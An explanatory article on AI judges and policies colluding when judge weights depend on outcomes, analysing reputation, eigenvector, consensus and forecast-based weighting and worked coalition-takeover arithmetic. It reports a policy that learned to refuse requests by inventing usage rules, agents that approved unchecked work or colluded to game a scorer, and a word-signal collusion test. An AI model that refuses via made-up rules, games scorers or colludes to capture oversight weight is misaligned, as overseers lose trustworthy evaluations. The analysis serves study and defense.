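# Collusion between AI models and the AI judges that grade them when a judge's weight depends on outcomes

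## Models graded by models, and judges whose influence can change

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that scores, ranks or approves another model's output. The graded model is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the system that chooses actions. Developers use AI judges where no program can check an answer and human graders cost too much, as with the quality of an essay or the completeness of a summary. A single judge has its own biases, so many developers use several, and some give more influence to the judges with better records. When influence can change in this way, a judge and a policy can each act so that the judge gains influence and the policy gains approval, while the verdict becomes less accurate.

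In training, the judge's score is the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small policies this way in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and the judge scored each one from 0 to 9. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above the prompt's average more likely and the others less likely. The judge's scores were the only measure of quality, so the policy learned to produce whatever the judge overrated. A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, but this takes much more computation during training.

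Judges also rank finished models. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a dataset in which 18 judges compared the answers of 45 models. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead studied pairs of AI agents that each complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work, so every agent is both policy and judge.

### Why developers weight judges

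A judge weight is one judge's share of the total influence on a combined score. Suppose three judges score an answer out of ten, and two give it 5 while the third gives it 9. The plain average is 6.3. If the third judge has weight w and the other two split the rest, the combined score is 5 + 4w, which is 7 when w is 0.5 and 8.2 when w is 0.8. Giving the third judge more weight makes the combined score more accurate if the answer deserves a 9, but less accurate if it deserves a 5.

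Judges differ enough for weighting to matter. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten judges and found no single best one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at deciding whether a summary stuck to its source, but among the weakest at deciding whether the summary was complete. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) calculated how much accuracy a plain average loses when judges are not equally reliable. As long as the differences are small, the loss grows with the square of the spread in reliability, so doubling the spread roughly quadruples the loss. If the judges are equally reliable, the loss is zero and weighting doesn't improve accuracy.

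### What moves a judge's weight

A developer cannot observe a judge's reliability directly and has to infer it. The outcome signal is whatever changes a judge's weight, and existing designs use three quite different signals.

The soundest outcome to base a judge's weight on is a verified result. For example, if a judge approves a program and the program passes its tests, the judge's weight goes up. This requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer or result that someone established without relying on the judges. Li and colleagues used scores from human experts. For each judge, they trained a predictor of how likely its score on a given text was to be close to the human score. For each text, they kept the judges with the highest predictions and weighted each in proportion to its prediction. On one task, checking answers against retrieved documents, the combined scores reached a rank correlation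 of 0.68 with the human scores, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. Fixed weights, fitted once to the human scores, reached 0.65, so most of the gain did not require choosing a new panel for every text.

Human scores are scarce, so many developers instead weight judges by their agreement with other judges. If four judges rate a summary poor and a fifth rates it excellent, the fifth loses weight. Ahn's method, AGORA, refines this approach. It estimates the quality of every item from the ratings, checks which judges' ratings rise and fall with that estimate, gives those judges more weight, and repeats. *Who can we trust?* (2026) likewise estimates each judge's reliability from pairwise comparisons alone. AGORA's gains over a plain average were consistent but small, between 0.005 and 0.027 in correlation with human ratings on three benchmarks.

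AGORA assumes that judges err independently. Ahn also looked at panels containing two models from the same family, which may share errors, and AGORA still beat the plain average in 96% of them. That is reassuring about accidental overlap, but it is little evidence about judges that coordinate. Ahn acknowledges that the result inherits any bias that all the judges share.

Some designs instead weight a judge by how well its own answers do when other models grade them. For example, a model that wins a writing contest gets a larger vote in the next one. Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, built a training method around such reputations, and *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) keeps the idea on the grounds that models with stronger track records should contribute more. But a track record of answering is indirect evidence of skill at grading. Li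 and colleagues found that skill at judging one quality of a summary does not carry over to judging another, so it seems optimistic to expect skill at writing to carry over reliably to judging.

### Collusion, and how it differs from fooling a judge

Collusion is behaviour by two or more models that benefits them jointly and makes the verdict less accurate, with or without an explicit agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it similarly, as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and warns that intent may be hard to ascribe to simpler systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires active communication, explicit or implicit, and treats anything less as coordination. That definition suits a search for hidden messages, but it leaves out too much for someone who has to rely on a verdict,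 since two models can do as much damage by drifting into approving each other's bad work as by planning to.

The most familiar route is explicit agreement, in which the models exchange messages about what to do, openly or in code. Luo and colleagues recount a case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test used a package repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside investigation found that the agents were trying to make the test's scorer pass tasks that could not be solved. Because the agents were working together against the scorer, the case falls short of collusion with a judge. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates open discussion between agents as the easiest form of collusion to detect, and cautions that training agents against the detector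 would push them towards less open forms.

Models can also collude by learned habit, without any intent to deceive. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the full work log, but the log was too long to send. The partner's work was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that followed the rule and rejected the work was usually told its verdict was wrong. After a few rounds, both agents were accepting work they had not checked.

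The remaining route is shared bias. A policy and a judge trained on similar data may have similar preferences, which lead the judge to overrate the policy's work even if the two never communicate or adapt to each other. Habit and shared bias are both forms of tacit coordination, which is collusion without communication. A sympathetic judge is one that rates a given policy higher than its work deserves, for whatever reason.

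A policy can also win a false high score from a judge that has no stake in the result. One policy that Liu and colleagues trained, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark whose default judge is the model GPT-4.1, these answers beat those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and placed the small model above much stronger ones, such as o4-mini. This is reward hacking, because the policy raised its measured reward without doing the task better.

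A fooled judge makes a mistake that a more capable or better-instructed judge might avoid. Under an explicit agreement, the judge can recognise bad work and pass it anyway, so making it more capable offers no protection. A judge acting from habit may never have assessed the work at all, because it was rewarded for approving rather than for checking. Shared bias most resembles being fooled, since the judge has no incentive to err. But the bias existed before the policy began to train and favours every policy of the same kind, whereas the fake refusals exploited a weakness that one policy found by trial and error. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because a policy may discover and exploit a judge's existing biases during training.

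### Two conditions for a self-reinforcing loop

Favouritism need not last. If a judge keeps overrating one policy and the outcome signal is any good, the judge's weight should fall. For favouritism to feed on itself, two conditions have to hold:

- the judge's verdict helps the policy;
- something that the policy or its allies do raises that judge's weight.

In the example of the three judges, suppose the answer deserves a 5 and the judge who gave it 9 is sympathetic. The combined score is still 5 + 4w, but the policy can now raise it either by writing a better answer or by doing something that increases w. When increasing w is easier, training will tend to produce that behavior, and the extra weight carries over to every later answer the same judge grades. Without the second condition, the policy merely has a lenient judge, whose influence the developer can still reduce.

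How the policy and its allies can raise a judge's weight depends on the outcome signal. If weight depends on verified results, the policy can try to bring about the result that its judge predicted. If it depends on agreement, allied judges can give matching verdicts, and if it depends on a judge's own success, allies can grade that judge's answers generously. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, the weighted verdicts on a model's answers become training data and also set that model's weight as a judge. This meets both conditions for the loop, but is not evidence that the models exploited it. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied had no judge weights to gain, so their collusion arose without the loop.

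### Paying a judge to report what it believes

Verified results seem to be the safest basis for weights, but an obvious way of scoring forecasts against them rewards exaggeration. Suppose a judge reports a probability p that a program will pass its tests, and earns p points if the program passes and 1 − p if it fails. A judge that believes the chance of passing is 0.7 expects 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p points, so it maximizes its expected score by reporting p = 1 instead of 0.7.

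A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest when the forecast matches the forecaster's belief, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier rule. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a version for an event that either happens or does not, in which a forecast of p earns 1 − 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it does not. Scores range from −1 for a forecast that was certain and wrong to 1 for one that was certain and right.

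For a judge whose belief is 0.7, four possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Score if the program passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The expected score is 0.58 − 2(p − 0.7)², so moving p away from 0.7 in either direction lowers the score by twice the square of the difference. The same algebra holds for any other belief.

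### Equilibrium, and why two liars can beat a rule that stops one

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, where no participant can gain by changing only its own. If a developer scores each judge separately with the quadratic rule, and no judge can affect the result, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. Each judge's score depends only on its own report and the result, so a judge that misreports alone lowers its own expected score. The definition does not cover two judges who change their reports together.

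Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate the gap with three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule above, honest reports give the three a total score of 1.76 if it rains and 0.56 if it does not. If all three instead report their average, 60%, the total is 2.04 if it rains and 0.84 if it does not, a gain of 0.28 either way. Because the rule is quadratic, replacing the forecasts with their average raises the total by twice the sum of their squared distances from that average, so forecasters who disagree more have more to gain. Joint misreporting that raises a group's total score whatever happens is called *arbitrage*, and a group that chooses its reports together is called a coalition.

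Other strictly proper rules share the quadratic rule's weakness. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) showed that forecasters who disagree can profit by coordinating under these rules. Neyman and Roughgarden state the general result that every strictly proper rule that scores each forecaster separately allows arbitrage unless all the forecasts already agree.

A coalition can still fail if a member expects to score better by reporting honestly. The forecaster who believes in a 90% chance of rain expects 0.82 from an honest report and only 0.64 from reporting 60%, so they will report honestly unless the others make up the difference. Neyman and Roughgarden assume that the forecasters can commit in advance to sharing the surplus so that each gains. Human forecasters would need an enforceable contract for that, but AI judges might not, because copies of one model that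 a developer trains on their combined score have no separate interests to reconcile.

The developer also loses information. When all three forecasters report 60%, the developer can't see that they ever disagreed or track which of them is the most accurate. A developer who sets judge weights by past accuracy would have to give all three the same weight.

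## How judges gain or lose weight, and how a group can take over the total

The influence a coalition of judges can gain depends on the formula that turns a judge's record into a weight. Under some formulas, three allies among ten models can end up with most of the total weight. Under others, a coalition gains little unless it outnumbers the honest judges or unless the texts it grades can change who gets to judge.

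### Reputation won in contests

In Sparta Alignment, the training method of Jiang and colleagues, two models answer the same instruction and the rest of the pool scores both answers out of ten. Each model has a reputation R, which is the same for all at the start. Each judge's weight is its share of the panel's total reputation, and the answer with the higher combined score wins. The two answers then become a training pair, from which every model in the pool learns to make the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely. The result also changes both contestants' reputations. Each one's new reputation is

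R + κ × (own score − opponent's score) × tanh(σ) × max(|Φ(z) − Φ(−z)|, ε).

Here κ is a constant step size, and σ measures how much the model's reputation has fluctuated recently. Since tanh(σ) lies between 0 and 1 and grows with σ, the reputations of erratic models change faster than those of stable ones. In the last factor, z is the difference between the two models' reputations divided by √(σ² + σ′²), where σ′ is the opponent's fluctuation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This factor is near 0 when the models are evenly matched and near 1 when they are badly mismatched, and the small constant ε keeps it above 0.

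Jiang and colleagues describe this last factor as a bigger reward for beating a stronger opponent. But the formula takes an absolute value, so a favourite that beats a much weaker model gains as much as an underdog that wins by the same margin. In the Elo system used in chess, a favourite gains little from an expected win, which slows its rise. Sparta's formula doesn't reduce the gain in this way, so models that get ahead can keep gaining at the expense of those they have already passed. A model gains or loses reputation only in contests where it competes, so judging badly doesn't lower its reputation.

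Suppose ten models have equal reputations, three of them are allies, and one ally competes against an outsider. The other eight models, including the two remaining allies, act as judges. If the six honest judges give both answers 6, while the two allies give their partner 10 and the outsider 1, the combined scores are 7.0 and 4.75, so the ally wins. It would win even if the honest judges rated the outsider's answer higher, as long as the gap was less than three points. Every such win raises the ally's reputation, lowers the outsider's, and adds a training pair that teaches the whole pool to write more like the ally.

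Sparta also reduces the weight of low-ranked judges. In the second iteration, the judge with the lowest reputation has its weight multiplied by 0. In the third, the second-lowest has its weight multiplied by 0.1, in the fourth the third-lowest by 0.2, and so on. After eight iterations, seven of ten judges have lost some or all of their influence, and they don't regain it if their rank improves. This is meant to keep unreliable judges from degrading the training data, but a coalition that wins the early contests could use it to reduce or remove its opponents' influence.

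Sparta works well without manipulation. Jiang and colleagues ran it on ten versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on different data, and the best resulting model matched or beat four self-training methods on 10 of 12 test sets. When they stopped updating reputations, the score for following instructions fell from 7.12 to 6.17 out of 10, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 81.3% to 76.5%. Some of that loss may come from worse matchmaking rather than worse judging, because Sparta also uses reputation to pair models of similar strength. Reputation was only weakly related to actual performance, with an average correlation of 0.21 across tasks. The ablations remove one part of the method at a time, and none adds a judge that favours an ally.

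*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* keeps this reputation system almost unchanged and adds an algorithm that chooses which instructions the models compete on. In pools of nine, eight and four models, the better of its two variants beat Sparta's average score over 12 benchmarks by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2%. Both methods weight judges by reputation, so these gains are not evidence that the weighting helps. In the better variant, the weighted score is also the policy's reward, so extra weight for a sympathetic judge would directly affect training. In the pool of four, only two models are left to judge when the other two compete, so a single ally starts with half the weight.

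The newer method has some safeguards. Contestants do not judge their own contests, and the judging prompt contains only the question and one answer, without the name of the model that wrote it. Reputations have a fixed minimum, since a negative reputation would make a judge's praise count against an answer. The step size also shrinks to half its starting value as a model completes more contests, which prevents large gains late in training but makes early gains harder to undo. In the two tasks for which the paper plots reputations, they settled by the fourth or fifth of eight iterations. According to the paper's ethics statement, someone who controlled one model in the pool could inflate that model's reputation, skew the judging and insert harmful training pairs, and giving low-reputation judges less weight only partially protects against this.

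### Trust passed on by trusted models

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) computes all the weights at once from the models' judgements of one another, whereas contest reputations change one result at a time. It is meant to measure traits on which reasonable judges may disagree, such as kindness. Two models answer an everyday question, and a judge drawn from the same pool compares the answers against a list of criteria, called a constitution. The judge writes a reflection on each answer, then picks one answer or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, and if it reverses its preference when the order changes, the comparison counts as a tie.

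From these comparisons, Chang and colleagues fit a statistical model of each judge's preferences and derive a trust matrix T. The entry in row i and column j is the estimated chance that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best in the whole pool, so each judge's trust adds up to 1. The weights t then have to satisfy

t = tT.

A model's weight is the sum, over all judges, of the judge's weight times its trust in that model. A model therefore has more weight when judges with high weight trust it. Although the weights depend on each other, only one set of weights that adds up to 1 fits this definition. Chang and colleagues find it with EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for rating the members of peer-to-peer networks. The algorithm starts from equal weights and repeatedly multiplies them by T until they stop changing. They also interpret a model's weight as the fraction of time it would spend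 as judge in the long run if one model judged at a time and chose as its successor the model whose answer it liked best.

The method assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution is also a better judge of whether others' behaviour fits it. Chang and colleagues find this likely for kindness but less so for plain speaking, since a plainspoken model may be no better at recognising the trait in others. Their best evidence that mutual trust can track ability comes from a test with right answers. They had 15 models judge one another's choices on 448 graduate-level science questions, without showing the judges the correct choices. The resulting ranking was close to the ranking by actual accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where 1 means identical order, though the model with the third-highest accuracy came eighth. The models had no instructions to favour anyone, so the test doesn't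 show how the ranking holds up against a coalition.

A simplified example shows what a coalition could do. It is an illustration, not a result from *EigenBench*. Suppose a pool consists of a coalition and a group of honest judges. Honest judges give a share a of their trust to the coalition, and coalition members give a share b of theirs to outsiders. Let x be the coalition's total weight. It consists of the trust that coalition members keep among themselves and the trust that honest judges give them:

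x = x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a.

Solving for x gives a/(a + b). The number of members matters only through its effect on a and b. Suppose three of ten models form the coalition and all ten write equally good answers. If everyone judges honestly, the three receive 30% of everyone's trust, so a is 0.3, b is 0.7 and the coalition holds 30% of the weight. The three then keep writing the same answers but give less and less of their trust to outsiders.

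| Trust given to outsiders (b) | Coalition's weight, t = tT | Coalition's score with equal judge weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 51% |

With equal judge weights, three biased judges can raise their group's share of the total score to 51% at most, because the seven honest judges keep 70% of the vote. Eigenvector weighting has no such limit. At b = 0.1, the first multiplication by T raises the group's share from 30% to 48%, as it would with equal weights. The second multiplication uses the new weights, so the group now has 48% of the vote and raises its share to 59%. The third raises it to 65%, and the share eventually levels off at 75%. Each biased judge then has a weight of 25%, while each honest judge has less than 4%.

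The coalition can gain weight even if its work is poor. If its answers are so bad that honest judges give it only 10% of their trust (a = 0.1), a third of an equal share, it still holds half the total weight when b is also 0.1. If honest judges lower a, the coalition can offset this by lowering b in proportion.

This takes a strong and reliable bias. For b to fall to 0.1 in this example, each member has to spread 90% of its trust over the three members and 10% over the seven outsiders, so it trusts an ally 21 times as much as an outsider. Under the statistical model in *EigenBench*, leaving ties aside, that means preferring the ally in about 21 of every 22 direct comparisons. A takeover on this scale would also be easy to notice. *EigenBench* converts weights to scores, with 1500 representing an equal share. Coalition members would score about 1660 and honest models about 1320. When eight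 well-known models judged one another's kindness, scores ranged only from 1435 to 1551, which means the most trusted judge had just under twice the weight of the least trusted. A coalition with b = 0.5 would be much harder to tell from a group of slightly better models.

The main safeguard in *EigenBench* is double blinding. Models answering a question don't know the criteria or that their answers will be judged, and judges don't know which model wrote an answer. To favour its allies, a model would have to recognise their answers from the text. Chang and colleagues tested what happens when a model can do this, and named the test after the greenbeard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have it. They instructed copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it, then added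 up to five of these copies to a pool of three ordinary personas of the same model.

The coalition's scores rose rapidly as it grew. The three ordinary personas' scores barely changed, even when they were outnumbered, but Chang and colleagues seem to have rescaled those three scores as a group, as they did in another test. If so, this means only that the coalition did not much change how the three compared with one another. Coalition members also sometimes ignored the instruction and picked an outsider's answer. Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let a coalition dominate the ranking once it was a majority. By the formula above, it would not need a majority if it gave outsiders little enough of its trust.

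*EigenBench* also lets a developer replace a fixed share of every judge's trust with a human's ratings. Chang and colleagues introduced this feature to combine human and AI judgements, but it could also limit a coalition. If the replaced share is 20% and the human gives the three allies their fair share of 30%, the coalition's weight at b = 0.1 drops from 75% to 58%, which is still almost twice its fair share. The human's ratings also prevent the coalition from taking the whole total, even if its members give outsiders no trust.

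### Closeness to the consensus

Some systems need weights for judges that nobody has vetted. In a decentralised inference network, independent operators run AI models on their own machines and earn payments for the answers, while other operators run judges that score them. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, studied a rule that weights these judges by how closely they agree with the rest. The consensus is the weighted average of the judges' scores, which run from 0 to 10. A judge's deviation d is the distance between its own score and the consensus, divided by 10. After each answer, the judge's weight w changes to

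w(1 + λ(0.5 − d)),

where λ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule then clips the result so that it stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. A judge gains weight if its score is within five points of the consensus and loses weight otherwise. Its payment also rises as d falls, so a judge that expects to be in the minority has two reasons to change its score.

Suppose five judges start with equal weights and grade an answer that deserves a 4. Honest judges give it 4, and colluders give it 10.

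| | Two colluders | Three colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| Deviation of honest judges | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Deviation of colluders | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Honest judges' weight multiplied by | 1 + 0.26λ | 1 + 0.14λ |
| Colluders' weight multiplied by | 1 + 0.14λ | 1 + 0.26λ |

With two colluders, the honest judges are closer to the consensus and gain relative weight, but with three, the colluders are closer and gain it instead. The rule gives more weight to whichever side is already larger, whether or not that side is honest. A coalition with a majority can therefore use the rule to reduce the influence of the only judges who might expose it. Under eigenvector weighting, even a minority of three judges in ten can take over.

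The multiplier is above 1 in all four cases in the table, so every judge gains absolute weight, even those who lose relative weight. This makes the maximum weight important. Suppose the judges keep grading similar answers and the maximum is twice the starting weight. With two colluders, the honest judges' growing weight first pulls the consensus down from 6.4 to about 5.8. Once the honest judges reach the maximum, the colluders' weights catch up and the consensus returns to 6.4. With three colluders, the consensus rises from 7.6 to about 8.2 before returning to 7.6. In both cases all five judges end up with equal weights, so the weighting no longer affects the consensus.

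If the maximum weight is more than about five times the starting weight and λ is small, the larger side can gain enough weight to leave the smaller side more than five points from the consensus. The smaller side then loses weight every round until it reaches the minimum. A low maximum prevents this, so it protects a minority of colluders as well as a minority of honest judges.

Tian and colleagues observed this levelling effect in their simulations. Most deviations were small, so many weights could rise to the maximum, and weighting then made little difference. In their tests with malicious judges, the weighted average behaved almost exactly like an unweighted one. Their five judges were small models that measure how similar an answer is to a reference text, not large language models that reason about quality, but the rule's arithmetic is the same for both.

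The 0.5 threshold is lenient. One of the five gave scores that had a correlation of −0.49 with the measure of answer quality that Tian and colleagues used as ground truth, so it tended to score better answers lower. Yet its average deviation from the consensus was only 0.21, small enough to gain weight in a typical round. Judges that colluded mildly would also gain weight nearly as fast as honest ones. If the two colluders in the example scored the answer 6 instead of 10, they would raise the consensus from 4 to 4.8, and their weights would grow by 0.38λ, against 0.42λ for the honest judges.

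Tian and colleagues conclude that trust in a judge should not depend only on its distance from a consensus that it helps to form. They suggest adding occasional tasks with stronger supervision, or looking at how judges from different model families disagree. They also warn that operators earn more when their answers get inflated scores, which gives them a reason to collude with judges.

### Reliability estimated from data

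A developer can also treat reliability as an unknown quantity and estimate it from a batch of judgements. *Who can we trust?* does this without human labels. Each answer has an unknown quality s, and each judge has an unknown noise level σ. The model assumes that judge k prefers answer i to answer j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)).

When two answers differ in quality by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 does so with probability 0.62. The method then searches for the values of s and σ that best explain all the judges' stated preferences together. During the search, a judge's disagreement with the current ranking counts in proportion to 1/σ, so disagreement from the judge with σ = 0.5 counts four times as much as disagreement from the judge with σ = 2. Combining judges this way worked better than plain averaging and better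 than a method that uses human labels to correct each judge's overconfidence.

The judges with low estimated noise were mostly those that rarely contradicted themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An honest judge that notices real differences should rank things consistently, but so will a judge that always puts its allies first and everyone else in a fixed order. The statistical model fits a single ranking to all the judges and treats preferences that clash with it as noise, which raises the estimate of σ. This limits a small coalition, but a coalition large enough to shape the ranking makes the honest judges look noisy instead. The formula also treats judges as independent, so it counts five copies of one AI model as five separate sources of evidence.

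With human labels, the developer can check judges' scores directly instead of inferring which judges are right from how much they agree with each other. Li and colleagues used human scores to train a separate predictor for each combination of judge, task and quality being scored. Each predictor uses features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic, to estimate the probability r that the judge's score will fall within a set distance of the human one. A judge chosen for the panel gets a weight equal to its r divided by the sum of r over the panel. Three judges with estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would get weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

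The two methods make different assumptions about reliability. In *Who can we trust?*, one noise level per judge was often enough for several aspects of quality, which suggests that a judge that is reliable on one aspect is reliable on the others. Li and colleagues found that reliability varied with the task and even with the text. Part of the difference may come from what each study measured, since a judge can be consistent on every aspect and still disagree with human experts on some of them.

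Labels prevent a coalition from gaining weight in the ways that the other formulas allow. Once Li and colleagues have trained the predictors, the judges' opinions of one another do not affect their weights, so a coalition gains nothing from mutual praise or from outnumbering the honest judges. It would have to score the labelled texts accurately and show favouritism only later, when there is no human score to compare with. It would not need many members then. For checking answers against retrieved documents, the best panel had only three of the ten judges, so two allies on that panel would hold most of the weight unless the third judge's estimate exceeded theirs combined. The predictors assess each judge separately, so they cannot detect when two judges tend to err in the same direction.

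The policy also has some influence, because the predictors take its text as input. On the same task, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to give full marks to long answers that their sources did not support. The predictors had learned this and rarely chose it for long answers, but chose it more often for shorter ones, where it was about as accurate as the other judges. A policy that Gemini 2.0 Flash happened to overrate could therefore get it onto the panel more often by writing shorter answers. This would meet the second condition for a self-reinforcing loop, that something the policy does raises the weight of a judge that favors it, even though the judge's record never changed. Li and colleagues trained and tested their predictors on existing datasets, whose texts were not written to influence the choice of judges.

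## Weighting judges by how well they predicted verified results

Suppose a judge forecasts something the developer can later verify, such as whether a program will pass its tests. The judge is then an "expert" in prediction with expert advice, a standard problem in learning theory. In each round, several experts state the probability of an event, and a learner combines their forecasts. Once the result is known, the learner adjusts the experts' weights. Theorists measure the learner's performance by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert over the same rounds. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The classical theory assumes that experts report what they believe.

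### Experts that want weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, dropped that assumption. Their motivating example was FiveThirtyEight, which combined election polls, weighted pollsters partly by past accuracy and published their ratings. A pollster might distort its numbers to protect its rating. The paper therefore studied experts that choose each report to maximise their own weight in the next round.

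Under the standard weighted-majority rule, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − η × loss, where the learning rate η is a constant between 0 and ½. With absolute loss, the loss is the distance between the forecast p and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Like the simple score of p or 1 − p points, this rule rewards exaggeration. A judge that believes the chance is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when it reports 1. On average, the judge loses a fraction 0.42η of its weight if it reports honestly, but only 0.3η if it reports 1. By the same algebra, a judge does best by reporting 1 whenever its belief is above 0.5 and 0 whenever its belief is below 0.5. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of two experts with beliefs of 0.49 and 1. Their average belief clearly favours the event, but their reports are 0 and 1, which average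 to a tie.

Quadratic loss, (p − result)², removes the temptation to misreport because it is a proper scoring rule with the sign reversed. But a developer who wants the combined forecast to do well on absolute loss gets a weaker guarantee when experts are selfish. With honest experts, a learner that follows one expert at random, in proportion to weight, has no regret, meaning that its average loss is no worse than the best expert's in the long run. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that no natural algorithm achieves this for absolute loss with selfish experts, whether or not the algorithm makes them honest. The best randomised method they found keeps its long-run loss to at most 2.62 times that of the best expert.

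### Shares of the total

A judge's influence depends on its share of the total weight, since doubling every judge's weight doesn't change any judge's influence. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) showed in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that an expert that wants a larger share can therefore gain by misreporting, even with quadratic loss.

Suppose five judges have equal weights and η = 0.5. Four report 0, and the fifth believes the event has a 0.5 chance of happening. The other four lose half their weight if the event happens and none if it doesn't, so each unit of weight the fifth judge keeps is a larger share of the total if the event happens. The fifth judge therefore gains more from being accurate when the others are wrong, and its best report is about 0.58. Reporting 0.58 instead of 0.5 only raises its expected share from 24.19% to 24.26%, but that still gives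 it a reason to misreport its belief and to guess what the others will report.

The solution came from wagering mechanisms, in which players stake money on their forecasts and the scheme divides the pool among them according to accuracy. In one such scheme, each player gets back its stake multiplied by 1 − (its own loss) + (the average loss, weighted by stake). Freeman and colleagues treat weight as the money. Each judge stakes only a fraction η of its weight per round, so a single bad forecast cannot ruin a good judge. A judge with weight w then has a new weight of

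w × (1 − η(ℓ − L)),

where ℓ is the judge's own loss and L is the weighted average loss of all the judges. With η = 0.5, a judge that has weight 0.2 and loss 0.1 when the average loss is 0.3 moves up to 0.22.

The gains and losses in weight cancel, so the weights still add up to 1 without rescaling. The judge's own loss also enters the average, with weight w, so each extra unit of loss lowers its new weight by ηw(1 − w). Its expected weight therefore falls linearly as its expected loss rises. An honest report minimizes the expected value of a proper loss, so it maximizes the judge's expected weight, whatever the other judges report. This guarantee requires a verified result for every forecast that counts, judges that care only about their weight in the next round, and results that neither the judge nor an allied policy can change.

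This method, the weighted-score update, has regret of at most 2√(T ln K) over T rounds with K judges. For five judges, that is about 0.08 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.025 after 10,000, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. The bound also holds when the learner uses the weighted average of the forecasts, if the loss function is convex, as quadratic loss is. For losses in general, no algorithm improves on this rate, even with honest experts.

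Under quadratic loss, making honest reporting optimal means accepting higher regret. The Hedge algorithm, which shrinks weights exponentially, can keep its regret to the order of ln K regardless of the number of rounds, but it does not make honest reporting optimal. On forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, the weighted-score update had almost the same regret as the standard multiplicative rule, though its regret was higher than Hedge can achieve.

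The extra regret is larger when a developer can run only one judge on each item and so never sees the other forecasts. The update for that case has regret that grows as T^(2/3), whereas the best methods for honest experts achieve √T. At 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 460 against 100, ignoring constants. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, proved that a tighter analysis could not improve the T^(2/3) rate for this algorithm. They leave open whether another algorithm that keeps experts honest could do better.

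Many developers want to pick a panel of judges for each item. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, considered applying the weighted-score update to whole panels, which requires one weight for every possible panel. Choosing panels of ten from 50 judges would take about ten billion weights. One of their alternatives adds random noise to each judge's accumulated loss and picks the judges with the lowest totals. Honest reporting is then only approximately optimal for a judge, and this guarantee holds with Laplace noise but not with Gaussian noise, which has lighter tails.

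### Judges that plan beyond the next round

The argument for honesty assumes that a judge looks only one round ahead, which is a strong assumption for a judge trained over thousands of rounds. A judge's report in this round also changes the other judges' weights, and the developer uses those weights to compute the average against which it compares losses in the next round. The judge's weight two rounds from now is therefore not a linear function of its loss in this round, so the argument fails if the judge looks that far ahead.

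Sadeghi and Fazel describe an earlier result that keeps regret at the order of √(T ln K) for experts that care about any mix of future rounds. It achieves only approximate honesty, because an expert's best report can differ from its belief by an amount of order 1/√T. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, were the first to combine no regret with exact honesty for such experts.

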